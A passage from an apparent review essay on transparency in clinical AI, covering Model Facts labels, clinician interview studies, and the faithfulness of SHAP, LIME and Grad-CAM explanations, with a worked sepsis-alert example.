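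A doctor can check a patient's heart rate but not a manufacturer's claim that it audits its software every month, so an institutional explanation is only as reliable as the institution that provides it. The manufacturer also has a commercial interest in what it discloses. Silcox, Rai and Sharma explain in *Trust, but Verify* that companies without secure patents may depend more on trade secrecy, which can be particularly important for training data. The limited-visibility position therefore relies on training history that companies may most want to hide, even though it may seem to ask less of them than full visibility does.

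### The Model Facts label

Sendak and colleagues' "Model Facts" label contains much of this information. They wanted it to reach clinicians through channels close to the software, since people often use models without looking at the research behind them. The table follows the expanded template in the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025).

| Part of the label | What it covers | What a doctor could learn about the sepsis alert |
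|---|---|---|
| Heading | Name, locale, version, approval date, last update, developer's contact details | Whether the label belongs to the version her hospital is running |
| Summary | A short description of the model | What the alert is for |
| Mechanism | Outcome, output, target population, time of prediction, source and type of input data, sensitive attributes among the inputs, place and period of the training data, type of model | Whether it uses clinical notes, and whose records the developers trained it on |
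| Validation and performance | Prevalence and several measures of accuracy for each group of patients | How many flags are correct in her own hospital |
| Fairness | Steps to reduce unfairness, from choosing the problem to maintaining the model | Whether anyone looked for groups the alert serves badly |
| Uses and directions | Intended user, benefits, the action an output should prompt, whether the model informs, augments or replaces clinical judgement | What to do when a flag appears |
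| Warnings | Risks, unsuitable settings and decisions, generalisability, when to stop using the model | That she should not rely on it in intensive care |
| Monitoring | How the hospital checks the model and the resulting care, and when it will update them | Whether anyone would notice if the alert got worse |
| Other information | Definition of the outcome, publications, trials, source of funding, who carried out external testing | How the developers decided which patients had sepsis |

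The main sections of the Model Facts label that Sendak and colleagues listed in 2020 do not include fairness or monitoring. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* explains that Duke expanded the label to meet a US disclosure rule.

The part headed "Mechanism" gives the type of model but not how the inputs combine to produce a score, which is the mechanism that matters for the full-visibility position. Abgrall and colleagues list ten things clinicians should know about a model. Their list includes much of the same information, but adds the model's main variables and their medical relevance. With that addition, a doctor could confirm, rather than guess, that a faster heart rate raises the sepsis score.

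The validation part has separate rows for the training patients, past patients at the hospital, later patients there, patients during live use, patients elsewhere and the target population. Two of its columns are easier to use than an AUC. One gives the share of flags that are correct (the positive predictive value) when the model catches 60% of cases, and the other gives the share of cases it catches when 20% of its flags are correct. Suppose that 2% of a hospital's patients have sepsis and the first column shows 20%. Among 1,000 patients, the model would flag 12 of the 20 with sepsis, miss the other 8 and wrongly flag 48 others.

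In the ACR Bulletin's *AI Transparency* (2021), Sendak and two Duke colleagues describe what prompted the label. They had trained a sepsis model only on structured data such as vital signs, medications, laboratory results and existing illnesses. A user who was asked how it worked said that it read all the notes looking for signs of sepsis. A doctor who believes this may assume that the model's output already reflects a nurse's note that the patient looks grey, and so give the note too little weight. A list of the model's inputs would correct her mistake by showing that notes are not among them.

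The second misunderstanding arose as clinicians gained experience with a tool and began to consider it for other purposes. They did not realise that developers usually test such tools for only one decision in one population, setting and period. One example was the question about using Duke's mortality model to decide who went to intensive care. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict In-Hospital Mortality* explains that Duke's one-page sheet for the model warns against using it to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit their care. The model predicts death at any point during the stay, and treatment during the stay may keep a patient's risk low. A hospital that withheld intensive care because of a low score could therefore withhold the treatment that the low score depended on.

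A doctor would not have found either mistake by looking at the model's processing for one patient. Someone who believes the model uses clinical notes might see that lactate contributed most to today's score and still think the model had used them. A perfect trace of how the mortality model reached 4% for one patient would not show that the figure assumes normal treatment. Facts about a model's inputs and limits are better for correcting mistakes about what it is for.

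The label can list only the misuses that someone has thought of, and doctors may not read it. Sendak and colleagues quote the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that publishing information is easy but getting it to the people who need it, in a form they can understand and assess, is hard. They note that researchers have tested "Drug Facts" boxes, a similar summary for medicines, in several randomised trials. But their own label still needed rigorous testing when they published it, and they presented it as a starting point for discussion.

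Hospitals and companies have since taken up the idea. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, announced in *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025) that 36 health systems and AI suppliers were moving forward with its version. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* (2024) has many of the same fields and adds fields for the level of clinical risk and any foundation model (a large general-purpose model) that the developer built the product on.

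### How far AI resembles a drug

Defenders of opaque AI often compare it with drugs, especially lithium. Doctors have used lithium to treat bipolar disorder for decades because trials showed that it worked, and few people would want them to stop until someone finds out why it works.

Chan (2023) considers this the best objection to the view that doctors should avoid opaque AI, but thinks the comparison fails. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about her patient led her to choose it, such as unstable mood and an age similar to that of the trial participants. When an opaque system recommends a treatment, she may know the ages of the people in its training data, but she can't tell whether age affected the recommendation.

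This difference matters less for the sepsis alert than Chan's argument suggests. Like a blood test, the alert doesn't choose a treatment. The doctor decides what to do about a score of 74 and can give her reasons for starting antibiotics or waiting. Chan also accepts the use of opaque AI as a "co-pilot", where doctors can confirm its suggestion independently, and for patients so desperately ill that they have little to lose.

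The objection is much stronger for systems that recommend treatments. Chan points out that such a system is most valuable when it finds something doctors would not have found, perhaps a drug that nobody has tried for this patient's illness. The doctor can look up the drug's trials, but they will be about other illnesses. Researchers could still validate the system by randomly assigning some patients to follow its recommendations and others to usual care. If the first group did better, this would show that following the system helps on average, but it would provide little evidence about a recommendation made to only three people in the trial.

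A lithium trial, by contrast, tests one drug for one illness in every participant. The comparison with drugs therefore suits AI systems that repeatedly make the same kind of judgement, such as the sepsis alert, but not systems like Mary's, which may give each patient a different, untested answer.

Lithium is also better understood than the comparison implies. Doctors know that the kidneys remove it from the blood, so they can predict that dehydration may raise its concentration to a dangerous level, and they can measure that concentration. Clinicians may have no comparable partial understanding of an opaque model. Silcox and colleagues warn that any medical product can fail in unpredictable ways when nobody understands its mechanism, and they recommend prospective testing in the setting where clinicians will use the software.

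Another difference is that a drug's composition is fixed. A lithium tablet made this year contains the same active ingredient as those in the old trials, whereas a software company can change its model overnight. Silcox and colleagues note that updates can correct faults quickly, but that an update sent to every hospital may have unexpected effects in some. A doctor who has learned from experience when to doubt the sepsis alert may find that the new version makes different mistakes.

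A model can also get worse even if its developers don't change it. Silcox and colleagues compare an ultrasound machine, which with good maintenance will work as well in several years as it does today, with software that reads ultrasound images. The software may work less well if a new machine produces sharper images than those it was trained on, even though sharper images would help a human reader. A model that uses health records faces the same problem when new drugs arrive or clinicians change how they record diagnoses.

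For this reason, a validation result for an AI system needs a place and a date. Sendak and colleagues want a new label whenever a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere, and version control that every user can consult. They liken the label's local figures to the data hospitals keep on which antibiotics still work against the bacteria on their wards. An antibiotic is a better comparison for a model than lithium is, because bacteria become resistant while the drug stays the same. A doctor who relied on a ten-year-old resistance table could choose a treatment that no longer works.

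## What clinicians say they need to know

Philosophers and developers have made most of the arguments so far. Researchers have also asked clinicians and medical students what they would want to know about an AI system, and their answers depend partly on what they think a doctor's job is.

### Two ideas of the doctor's role

In 2021 Funer and colleagues interviewed 15 German medical students for about 56 minutes each. The students were in their fourth or fifth year and had worked full-time in hospitals for at least five months. They discussed two imaginary systems. One guided surgeons during abdominal operations, for instance by suggesting where to cut. The other was an app that predicted the course of chronic kidney disease and helped plan treatment.

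The students wanted proof that doctors would do better with such a system than without it. Funer and colleagues also found two types of reasoning, which they call "the one relying" and "the one controlling".

"The one relying" believes that mistakes are unavoidable in medicine, so a doctor should choose whatever causes the least harm on average. On this view, if studies show that a system reduces errors, she is right to use it even if it harms a particular patient, and she isn't to blame as long as she told the patient about the risks. She therefore needs to know the system's benefits and risks, and that a competent body has checked the evidence. One student admitted to having little interest in how the system achieved its results.

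"The one controlling" also accepts that mistakes happen, but thinks a doctor has a duty to check that the output is right for each patient, and is at fault if she passes on an error she should have noticed. She therefore needs to know what data the system learned from, roughly how machine learning works, and how the system reached its recommendation. One student wanted the surgical system, before proposing a cut, to mark the structures it had recognised so that the surgeon could see if it had misidentified one.

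Neither type fits the limited-visibility position. "The one relying" wants less, since she doesn't ask about training data, and is closer to Holm's Validation View. She would trust the sepsis alert for a patient on beta blockers unless whoever approved the alert had warned her. "The one controlling" wants an account of the processing as well as the training history.

Funer and colleagues acknowledge that checking every output could lead to more errors overall. Suppose the kidney app picks the better of two treatments for 90 patients out of 100, and a doctor overrules it ten times. If six of those ten recommendations were wrong, 92 patients get the better treatment, but if only three were wrong, 86 do. Overruling the app helps only if more than half of the recommendations she rejects are wrong. "The one controlling" assumes that understanding the system will make her good enough at spotting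 wrong recommendations, but interviews can't establish that it will.

Funer and colleagues don't say how many students belonged to each type, and some students combined the two. Five of the seven quotations they use to illustrate "the one relying" come from one student, and they quote another student in support of both types. The types are therefore safer to treat as arguments that a doctor might find persuasive than as kinds of doctor.

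### Limited interest in algorithms

The 20 clinicians whom Schopp and colleagues interviewed about brain stimulators had much more experience. All had published in the field, and nine were professors. Nine of the 20 saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or the number of layers in a network. Eleven were most concerned about the output, especially whether it was safe and would help patients, and seven wanted clearly defined safety limits. Without prompting, only three mentioned formal explanation methods, such as a ranking of the most influential inputs or an example of how a different input would have changed the output.

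These numbers seem to support limited visibility, but a doctor may want to know why a patient scored 74 without caring how many layers the network has. The other 17 clinicians didn't mention explanation methods, but that doesn't mean they rejected them. Three clinicians wanted access to the raw data behind the system's decisions, which is more than either position requires.

One of the 20 described a project in which an algorithm gave weight to a hormone level. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician recognised that the hormone only indicated that a patient was taking a drug reserved for the very sick. An accuracy figure would not have revealed this. The clinician noticed it because someone had shown which inputs mattered, so this information may be useful even to people with no interest in algorithms.

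Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 UK clinicians who read electrocardiograms, including emergency doctors, cardiologists and general practitioners. Most did not feel they needed to understand how a future AI system reached its interpretation, as long as it was highly accurate. One emergency doctor wanted to know less, because there was already too much to take in. But a few thought explanations would help them learn a system's weaknesses, or reassure patients that doctors understood the systems they used.

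The condition of high accuracy matters because an explanation can reveal few errors in a system that is almost never wrong. About four in ten of the invented sepsis alert's flags are wrong, so a doctor who would accept a near-perfect system without an explanation might still want one for this alert.

The same clinicians distrusted the computerised readings that electrocardiogram machines already produce, and some had learned early in their training to ignore them. A junior doctor recalled being terrified when a monitor reported a serious type of heart attack that the doctor could not see on the trace. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues also showed the interviewees a display from their own algorithm, which coloured the trace to mark an abnormality and so would at least have shown the junior doctor where to look. Many liked it, although one consultant feared that highlighting one area would make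 doctors neglect others.

### Rankings from the Geneva workshops

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro et al., 2026) describes six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals. Only 11 of the 31 panel members were health professionals. The others included patients, carers, medical students, software developers and administrators, so the results are not percentages of clinicians.

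In the second workshop, participants classified possible requirements as essential, useful or accessory, and 84% called human review essential. Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests that 25 people voted and that 21 of them made up the 84%. In the fourth workshop, 27 participants rated the minimum transparency they would need on each item before accepting each of five uses of AI. The table gives selected results.

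| Requirement | Called it essential | Average minimum transparency (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of an automated decision | 84% | 8.2 |
| Model's confidence level | 68% | 8.7 |
| Explanation of the determining factors | 68% | 8.6 |
| Documentation of the training data | 68% | 7.6 |
| Reports on performance and bias | 32% | 8.1 |
| Concrete examples and limits | 32% | 8.1 |
| General functioning of the model | 24% | 7.1 |

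The panel was much more interested in what had determined a decision than in how the model works in general. This gives some support to people who want explanations of individual outputs. The order of the other items depends on whether they are ranked by average rating or by how many people called them essential. Twice as many people called training-data documentation essential as performance reports, but performance reports had the higher average rating. Individual ratings varied widely, so small differences between the averages mean little.

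Human review is compatible with both positions. It ensures that a person looks at the decision, but she may still lack the information to judge it. If a second doctor reviews the 71-year-old's score of 74, she faces the same question as the first doctor about what she needs to see.

The average rating rose as AI became more involved in care. It was 6.5 for a chatbot used by the public, 7.2 for a tool that summarises documents for clinicians, 7.4 for triage, and 7.7 for both diagnosis and treatment. Triage, which determines who gets seen first, is probably the most similar of these to the sepsis alert. Participants considered it the riskiest use, and it was where they most wanted the determining factors explained.

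Before giving these ratings, the panel heard a briefing of up to 20 minutes on explanation methods and their limits. Their average rating for each use changed by no more than 0.25 points from the previous workshop. Bjelogrlic and colleagues conclude that technical knowledge doesn't seem to substitute for transparency, but they note that one short talk is a weak test and that a longer course might change people's minds.

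Panel members who agreed on a requirement did not always agree on how to meet it. In the last workshop, the panel judged concrete proposals for each requirement. Proposals for displaying a model's confidence had the second-lowest average score, although 68% had called that information essential.

### Training data and figures that clinicians can use

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They showed the interviewees three documents filled in for the same model: the Model Facts label, a "Model Card" meant mainly for developers, and the TRIPOD-AI checklist for research papers.

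Most of the clinicians wanted to compare their patient with the patients in the training data. They asked where those patients came from, how many there were and whom the developers had left out. One wondered whether a model trained on cancer patients at one stage of spread to the lymph nodes would suit patients at the next stage. The interviewees liked the first page of Model Facts best, but it lacked some of these details. Similarly, nine of the 20 people Schopp and colleagues interviewed thought charts and summary statistics would help them understand the training data.

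Some clinicians wanted to know how many patients a model was trained on because they took the number as a sign of quality. But a model trained on a million badly labelled records may perform worse than one trained on ten thousand good ones. Test results are a more direct guide, though the clinicians had trouble with those too. One pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be a poor choice if its balance of sensitivity and specificity didn't suit the clinical question. Another could work out what a performance figure meant, but not whether it was good.

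Someone has to judge whether the sepsis alert's 59% positive predictive value is good enough. More statistics won't settle this, because the answer depends on how much harm an unnecessary course of antibiotics does compared with a missed infection. A hospital could make that judgement once and put it on the label instead of leaving it to each doctor.

Both groups wanted clear warnings about unsuitable uses. Mingels and colleagues describe a tool designed to estimate the risk of breast cancer returning after curative treatment. When others used it to help choose the first treatment, it led to inadequate recommendations. The AI experts said that developers often write these warnings too vaguely, and that people without clinical training struggle to judge which limits matter.

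The experts thought the safest solution was software that blocks predictions for patients outside its scope, but the clinicians disagreed among themselves. One argued that doctors should decide whom a limit applies to, because some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests. Fitness is a good reason to offer a 72-year-old a treatment meant for younger people, but a weaker reason to trust a prediction from a model that nobody has tested on people over 70. Even if the doctor is right that a patient resembles a 65-year-old, she would be guessing that the model is as accurate for that patient as for younger ones.

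### Watching clinicians use a system

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports on an 18-month study of a Norwegian project, including 73 hours spent observing clinicians. The project's developers had built a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The developers asked clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the model, but the clinicians couldn't give useful answers, even with mock-ups.

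The team therefore tried the system without explanations. Three clinicians used it with nine infants, and saw each prediction only after they had decided on further care themselves. For the first infant, the prediction matched their assessment, and they had little to say. For the second, the model gave a risk of 1%, although they were slightly worried. One of them then asked whether she could see what the model had detected.

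The developers also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement about an infant by replaying the same ten seconds of video until all three saw the sign. This gave the developers the idea of a graph showing the model's risk estimate for every five seconds of video. For the third infant, the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence without other signs.

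The most informative case was the eighth infant, for whom the model predicted a 76% risk while the clinicians thought the risk was low. One clinician wondered what she had missed, so she watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to follow the child more closely.

The graph is a more detailed output that shows clinicians which part of the input to check, but not how the model turns movements into a risk. It was enough for the clinician who had asked to see what the model had seen, although her request sounded like a demand for access to the model's processing. For the sepsis alert, a similar display might plot the score hour by hour beside the patient's measurements. If the score jumped from 50 to 74 when the lactate result arrived, the doctor could repeat the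 lactate test without knowing how the model had weighed the result.

A doctor can make this kind of comparison only if she has her own opinion. The Norwegian clinicians were specialists who had already examined the infant, whereas a doctor who sees a sepsis flag before she sees the patient has nothing to compare it with. With only nine infants, Sporsem and colleagues could not establish whether the graph made anyone's decisions more accurate. For example, closer follow-up of the eighth infant may have caught a real case early or worried the parents unnecessarily.

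### Trust and better decisions

Much of the wider research is about what makes people trust AI. Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, reviewed 40 studies of patients, clinicians and others. They conclude that many physicians don't want an engineer's understanding of a system but do want openness about its data, development and testing. They also cite two studies in which information about a system's inner workings increased trust in it or willingness to use it.

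The review by Mertz and colleagues is inconsistent about whether explanations of outputs increase physicians' trust. It lists five studies as evidence that they do, but later cites two of the five as finding that they do not. One of those two is an Australian study whose title states that explainability does not improve biochemistry staff's trust. The review therefore provides less support for explanations than a count of five studies suggests.

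Even a consistent result about trust would leave the main question open, because people can trust a system more without using it better. Of the sepsis alert's 459 flags, 271 were correct and 188 were false. Suppose doctors act on 60% of each kind. The hospital then adds the explanation they asked for, they feel more confident, and they act on 80% of each. They now treat about 54 more patients who have sepsis and 38 more who don't, but they are no better at telling correct flags from false ones.

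A doctor who sees no need for the training history may still make fewer mistakes if she has it. Five of the studies in the review found that physicians trust a system more when it agrees with them, and some of Schopp and colleagues' interviewees said the same. But a system can correct a doctor's mistake only when it disagrees with her, so a hospital that gave clinicians whatever made them most comfortable might end up with a system that rarely changed their decisions.

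The samples are also too small to show how common any of these opinions is. Nine of the 20 clinicians in Schopp and colleagues' study saw little value in technical details. Even if the 20 had been drawn at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 68%. They were not drawn at random, and only two of the 26 women the team contacted took part. Mingels and colleagues invited 26 clinicians, of whom 18 declined or did not take part, eight of them for lack of time. People too busy for an interview about AI may also be too busy to read a label, so the volunteers probably want more information than the average clinician.

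What people ask for depends partly on what researchers show them. Interviewees who saw documents in Mingels and colleagues' study suggested ways to improve the documents, and those who saw a coloured trace in Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues' study said visual displays were helpful. Bjelogrlic and colleagues acknowledge that their workshops measured preferences, not behaviour. They propose adding the features their panel accepted to AI tools already in use at the hospital, then measuring whether people follow correct outputs and reject wrong ones.

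## How a model's processing is explained, and how accurate the explanations are

A doctor who asked how the sepsis alert arrived at 74 would get a post hoc explanation, whose value depends on how closely it matches what the model did.

### Dividing a risk between two measurements

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the patient's measurements, and the result is her predicted risk.

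Suppose a simplified alert estimates the probability of sepsis from only lactate and blood pressure. With neither value, it gives the average risk of 10%. For the 71-year-old, it gives 20% with her lactate alone, 16% with her blood pressure alone and 40% with both. Together the two measurements raise the estimate by 30 points, but how much each one contributes depends on which is added first.

| Order | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
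|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Blood pressure first | 40 − 16 = 24 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| Average | 17 | 13 |

The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. The general formula for an input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| and |F| are the numbers of inputs in each, and f(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are available. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the group S comes before i. With two inputs it is always ½, so:

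lactate = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 16) = 5 + 12 = 17

blood pressure = ½ × (16 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 20) = 3 + 10 = 13

The display would show a baseline of 10, plus 17 for lactate and 13 for blood pressure, making 40. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way of assigning points to inputs that meets three conditions. The points must add up to the model's output, and a missing input must get none. If developers change the model so that an input matters at least as much as before, its points must not fall.

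Even correct Shapley values don't show how much of a measurement's contribution depends on the other measurements. Here, lactate alone adds 10 points and blood pressure alone adds 6. Their combination adds another 14, which the formula splits equally, so the display shows 17 for lactate and 13 for blood pressure. Suppose the doctor learns that the blood sample stood too long before testing, which can raise lactate. She might subtract 17 from 40 and conclude that the risk is 23%, but without the lactate the model would return 16%. A model that simply added 17 points for this lactate and 13 for this blood pressure would produce the same display, and it would return 23% without the lactate.

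A model with 22 inputs has more than four million possible groups of inputs, so programs usually estimate the values. Most models also can't run with arbitrary gaps in their data, so the program fills the gaps with data from other patients. It often does this as if the inputs were unrelated, which Lundberg and Lee describe as an optional simplification. The program may then pair one patient's dangerously low blood pressure with another's normal lactate. Part of the explanation would then come from the model's response to combinations of readings that rarely occur in real patients.

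### Contributions and causes

Lactate is a sign of how ill the woman is, so the 17 points do not mean that it caused part of her illness or that lowering it would make her safer. Lowering it would not clear an infection.

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, showed how much an input's contribution to a prediction can differ from its causal effect. They simulated hospital patients, so they knew every cause, and trained a model on 20,000 of them to predict kidney disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. The model had an AUC of 0.80 in another 100,000 simulated patients. They then calculated the model's SHAP values.

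Insulin ranked as the most important input, although it had no effect on kidney disease in the simulation. Diabetes caused both the disease and the insulin prescriptions, and the model had no record of diabetes. Smoking ranked last because it caused kidney disease by raising blood pressure, which the model already had as an input. The model predicted a lower risk for older patients, although age raised the risk in the simulation. Both age and kidney disease made hospital admission more likely, so among patients in hospital, the younger ones were more likely to have the disease.

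The result for age weakens one of the main arguments for showing doctors explanations, which is that they could catch a bad model by noticing a factor that works in the wrong direction. Here the odd direction was correct for hospital patients, and a doctor who rejected the prediction because of it would have been mistaken. The lung-infection model's rule about asthma looked just as absurd, and London defended it on similar grounds. Carriero and colleagues add that fully transparent models have the same problem, so a points scale would not avoid it. An odd direction is a good reason to investigate a model, but a doctor treating one patient usually can't tell whether it is a fault.

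### Heat maps, altered inputs, past cases and simple scores

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the areas that contributed most to the output. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used a common method called Grad-CAM on a network that reads chest X-rays. The network's last layers divide the image into a 10-by-10 grid and record 1,024 features for each square. Grad-CAM multiplies each feature by its weight in the score for a finding such as pneumonia, adds up the results in each square and colours the squares with positive totals. The map shows a doctor which part of the lung raised the score, but not which of the 1,024 features did so or what any of them means medically.

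A counterfactual explanation describes how the output would change if an input were different. For the sepsis alert, it might read, "With a lactate of 1.6 instead of 2.6, the score would have been 58." Anyone can check this by rerunning the model with the new value, so it can be exactly right about the model. Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, report the work of an expert group convened by the UK's medicines regulator. They think counterfactuals could help patients see how to reduce their risk. But for the simulated kidney model, a counterfactual could show a lower risk without insulin, and a diabetic patient who acted on it could be seriously harmed.

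A similar-case display retrieves past patients whose records resemble the new one. For the 71-year-old, it might list 20 patients, 13 of whom turned out to have sepsis. The doctor can read their charts and decide whether they are like her patient. However, the developers choose what counts as similar. If they compare only raw measurements, the display will be the same whichever model the hospital uses, so it can't explain what this model did.

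An interpretable model needs no separate explanation. *Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine* (Raghupathi, 2026) gives the example of CURB-65, a pneumonia severity score that assigns one point each for confusion, raised urea, a breathing rate of 30 or more, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. If the 71-year-old has pneumonia, she gets at least two points. If her daughter says that she has been confused for years, the doctor knows to question the point for confusion and what the score would be without it. The Shapley display did not let the doctor do this for lactate.

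The UK group also compared the accuracy of three models on 10,000 synthetic patient records. Logistic regression predicted heart attacks better than a neural network did, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.80. A random forest, which is harder to follow than logistic regression, reached 0.96.

### Ways an explanation can mislead

As the highlighted kidney showed, a heat map doesn't reveal which feature of a bright area mattered to the model. Holm calls this the "interpretability gap" and notes that people tend to confirm what they already believe. A doctor who sees a shadow in the bright area will probably assume that the model responded to the shadow. Holm suggests adding text that names the feature. That would help only if the text were accurate, and the written reasons that language models give may also be inaccurate.

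In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues object more broadly that the reasons an explanation program gives may not be the actual reasons for the output. The program typically fits a simple model to the outputs of a complex one, often only for cases close to the patient's, and the match is imperfect. People who read the explanations gain "ersatz understanding", the paper's term for a false impression that they know how the system works. Babic and colleagues think a doctor could be worse off than if she had simply known that the model was opaque, because a neat explanation may make her overconfident.

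This criticism fits LIME well. LIME makes slightly altered copies of a patient's data, collects the model's predictions for them and fits a simple formula to the results. The criticism fits Grad-CAM on the X-ray network less well, because Grad-CAM uses the network's own features and weights. The values in the underlying map, including the negative ones, add up to the network's score, apart from a constant and a fixed multiplier. A counterfactual doesn't approximate the model at all. Babic and colleagues even recommend something close to counterfactuals when they say users should be able to request outputs for different inputs.

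They also complain that explanations are unstable. Changing a few pixels may leave an image looking the same but produce a very different explanation. LIME can be unstable even when the image doesn't change. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), small differences in how LIME samples the altered copies can lead to different explanations for the same patient and model. A doctor who reopened the chart might find that age had replaced breathing rate as the main factor.

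A stable explanation can still be inaccurate. A program that always coloured the middle of the chest would be stable but explain nothing. And if a tiny change in the image alters how the model reaches its output, an accurate explanation should change too.

### Tests of faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies the inputs that influenced the model's output. They have no known correct explanation to compare it with, so they test it by altering the model or the input and measuring the effect.

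Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned values in image models with random numbers, one layer after another. A heat map that depends on what a model has learned should then change completely. Maps from Grad-CAM and from a simple method based on gradients did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same.

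In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained models until the models had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. If a heat map looks the same whether a model learned from true diagnoses or random ones, it can't explain how the model connects a scan with a disease. The methods that failed produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model. A neat outline of the object looks plausible, so the researchers warn against judging heat maps by eye.

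Later work made the results for individual methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the random-number test with images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. Whether a method passes therefore depends partly on the task researchers choose for the test.

Tests on medical images have a similar problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven heat-map methods on a model that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The deletion test removed the parts of a scan that a map ranked highest and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell, using the area under the confidence curve. A smaller area means that confidence fell faster. The table shows the average area for three of the methods and for removing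 parts at random, first by painting them black and then by making the model ignore them.

| Order of removal | Parts painted black | Parts ignored by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

When black patches replace the removed parts of a scan, the heat maps seem hardly better than chance, probably because the patches are so unlike anything in a real scan that they disrupt the model wherever they are. When the model ignores the removed parts instead, all three methods clearly beat random removal. A manufacturer could therefore make the same heat maps look worthless or quite good by choosing how to test them. Poolpol and colleagues also found that most of the methods marked the lesion in malignant cases, but the methods' scores differed considerably. Their model was right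 only 57% of the time, and they tested it on 116 scans, so the ranking of methods may not hold for better models.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, tested six explanation methods on health records from MIMIC-IV, a large public collection of hospital data. They trained three kinds of model to predict death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes, making nine combinations of model and task. They then removed the entries that each method ranked as important, and separately those it ranked as unimportant. If an explanation is faithful, removing the important entries should change the prediction a lot, and removing the unimportant ones should change it little. They compared every method with a random choice of entries.

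SHAP beat the random choice in all nine combinations, but LIME and DeepLIFT, another established method, each lost to it in three. Integrated gradients, which tracks how the output changes as the inputs move from a reference value to the patient's own, also beat the random choice in all nine, and it beat SHAP in seven. A doctor who saw a LIME display could therefore have been looking at a list no better than a random one. Fan and colleagues gave LIME only 200 altered copies per patient, and it might have done better with more. They reject SHAP and LIME partly because of the computing time, and estimate that SHAP would need 300 hours for 137,778 patients. That is about eight seconds per patient, which would matter to someone auditing a whole hospital but not to a doctor with one patient.

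### Faithful maps and wrong outputs

An explanation can pass such tests without helping anyone find errors. Chapagai and colleagues trained two models on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. Between 47% and 66% of the findings flagged at each site were wrong. Yet both models' Grad-CAM maps passed a version of Adebayo and colleagues' test with random numbers.

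The hottest point of the better model's map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of 520 findings. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline for 88.8%. The maps may still have been faithful, since the model may have responded to something outside the outline. Larger models may not close the gap, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which includes X-rays of collapsed lungs.

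Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether the maps could be used to tell correct flags from wrong ones. For each flag, they measured how strongly the heat was concentrated in the chest. At the training hospital, the heat was more concentrated for a correct flag than for a wrong one 48% of the time with one model and 52% with the other, about what chance would give. The distance between a flag's score and the threshold was a better indicator. It was larger for the correct flag 65% and 66% of the time.

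In Hanoi, one model's maps became somewhat informative (62%), but its scores were still better (69%). Of its flags there, 56.6% were false. A hospital could reduce that share to 42.1% by keeping only the half with the highest scores, or to 50.3% by keeping the half with the most concentrated maps. Chapagai and colleagues think wrong flags are hard to spot on a map because the model has detected something in the chest that looks like strong evidence of disease, just as it does when a flag is correct.

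Their measure is crude because it counts heat on the wrong lung as heat in the chest, and a radiologist might notice that mistake. They did not ask any radiologists to use the maps, and whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs has to be tested in experiments on people. Still, the score alone would have given a doctor a better warning than this measure of the map did, and people on both sides already want doctors to see the score.

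### Idealised models and uses away from the bedside

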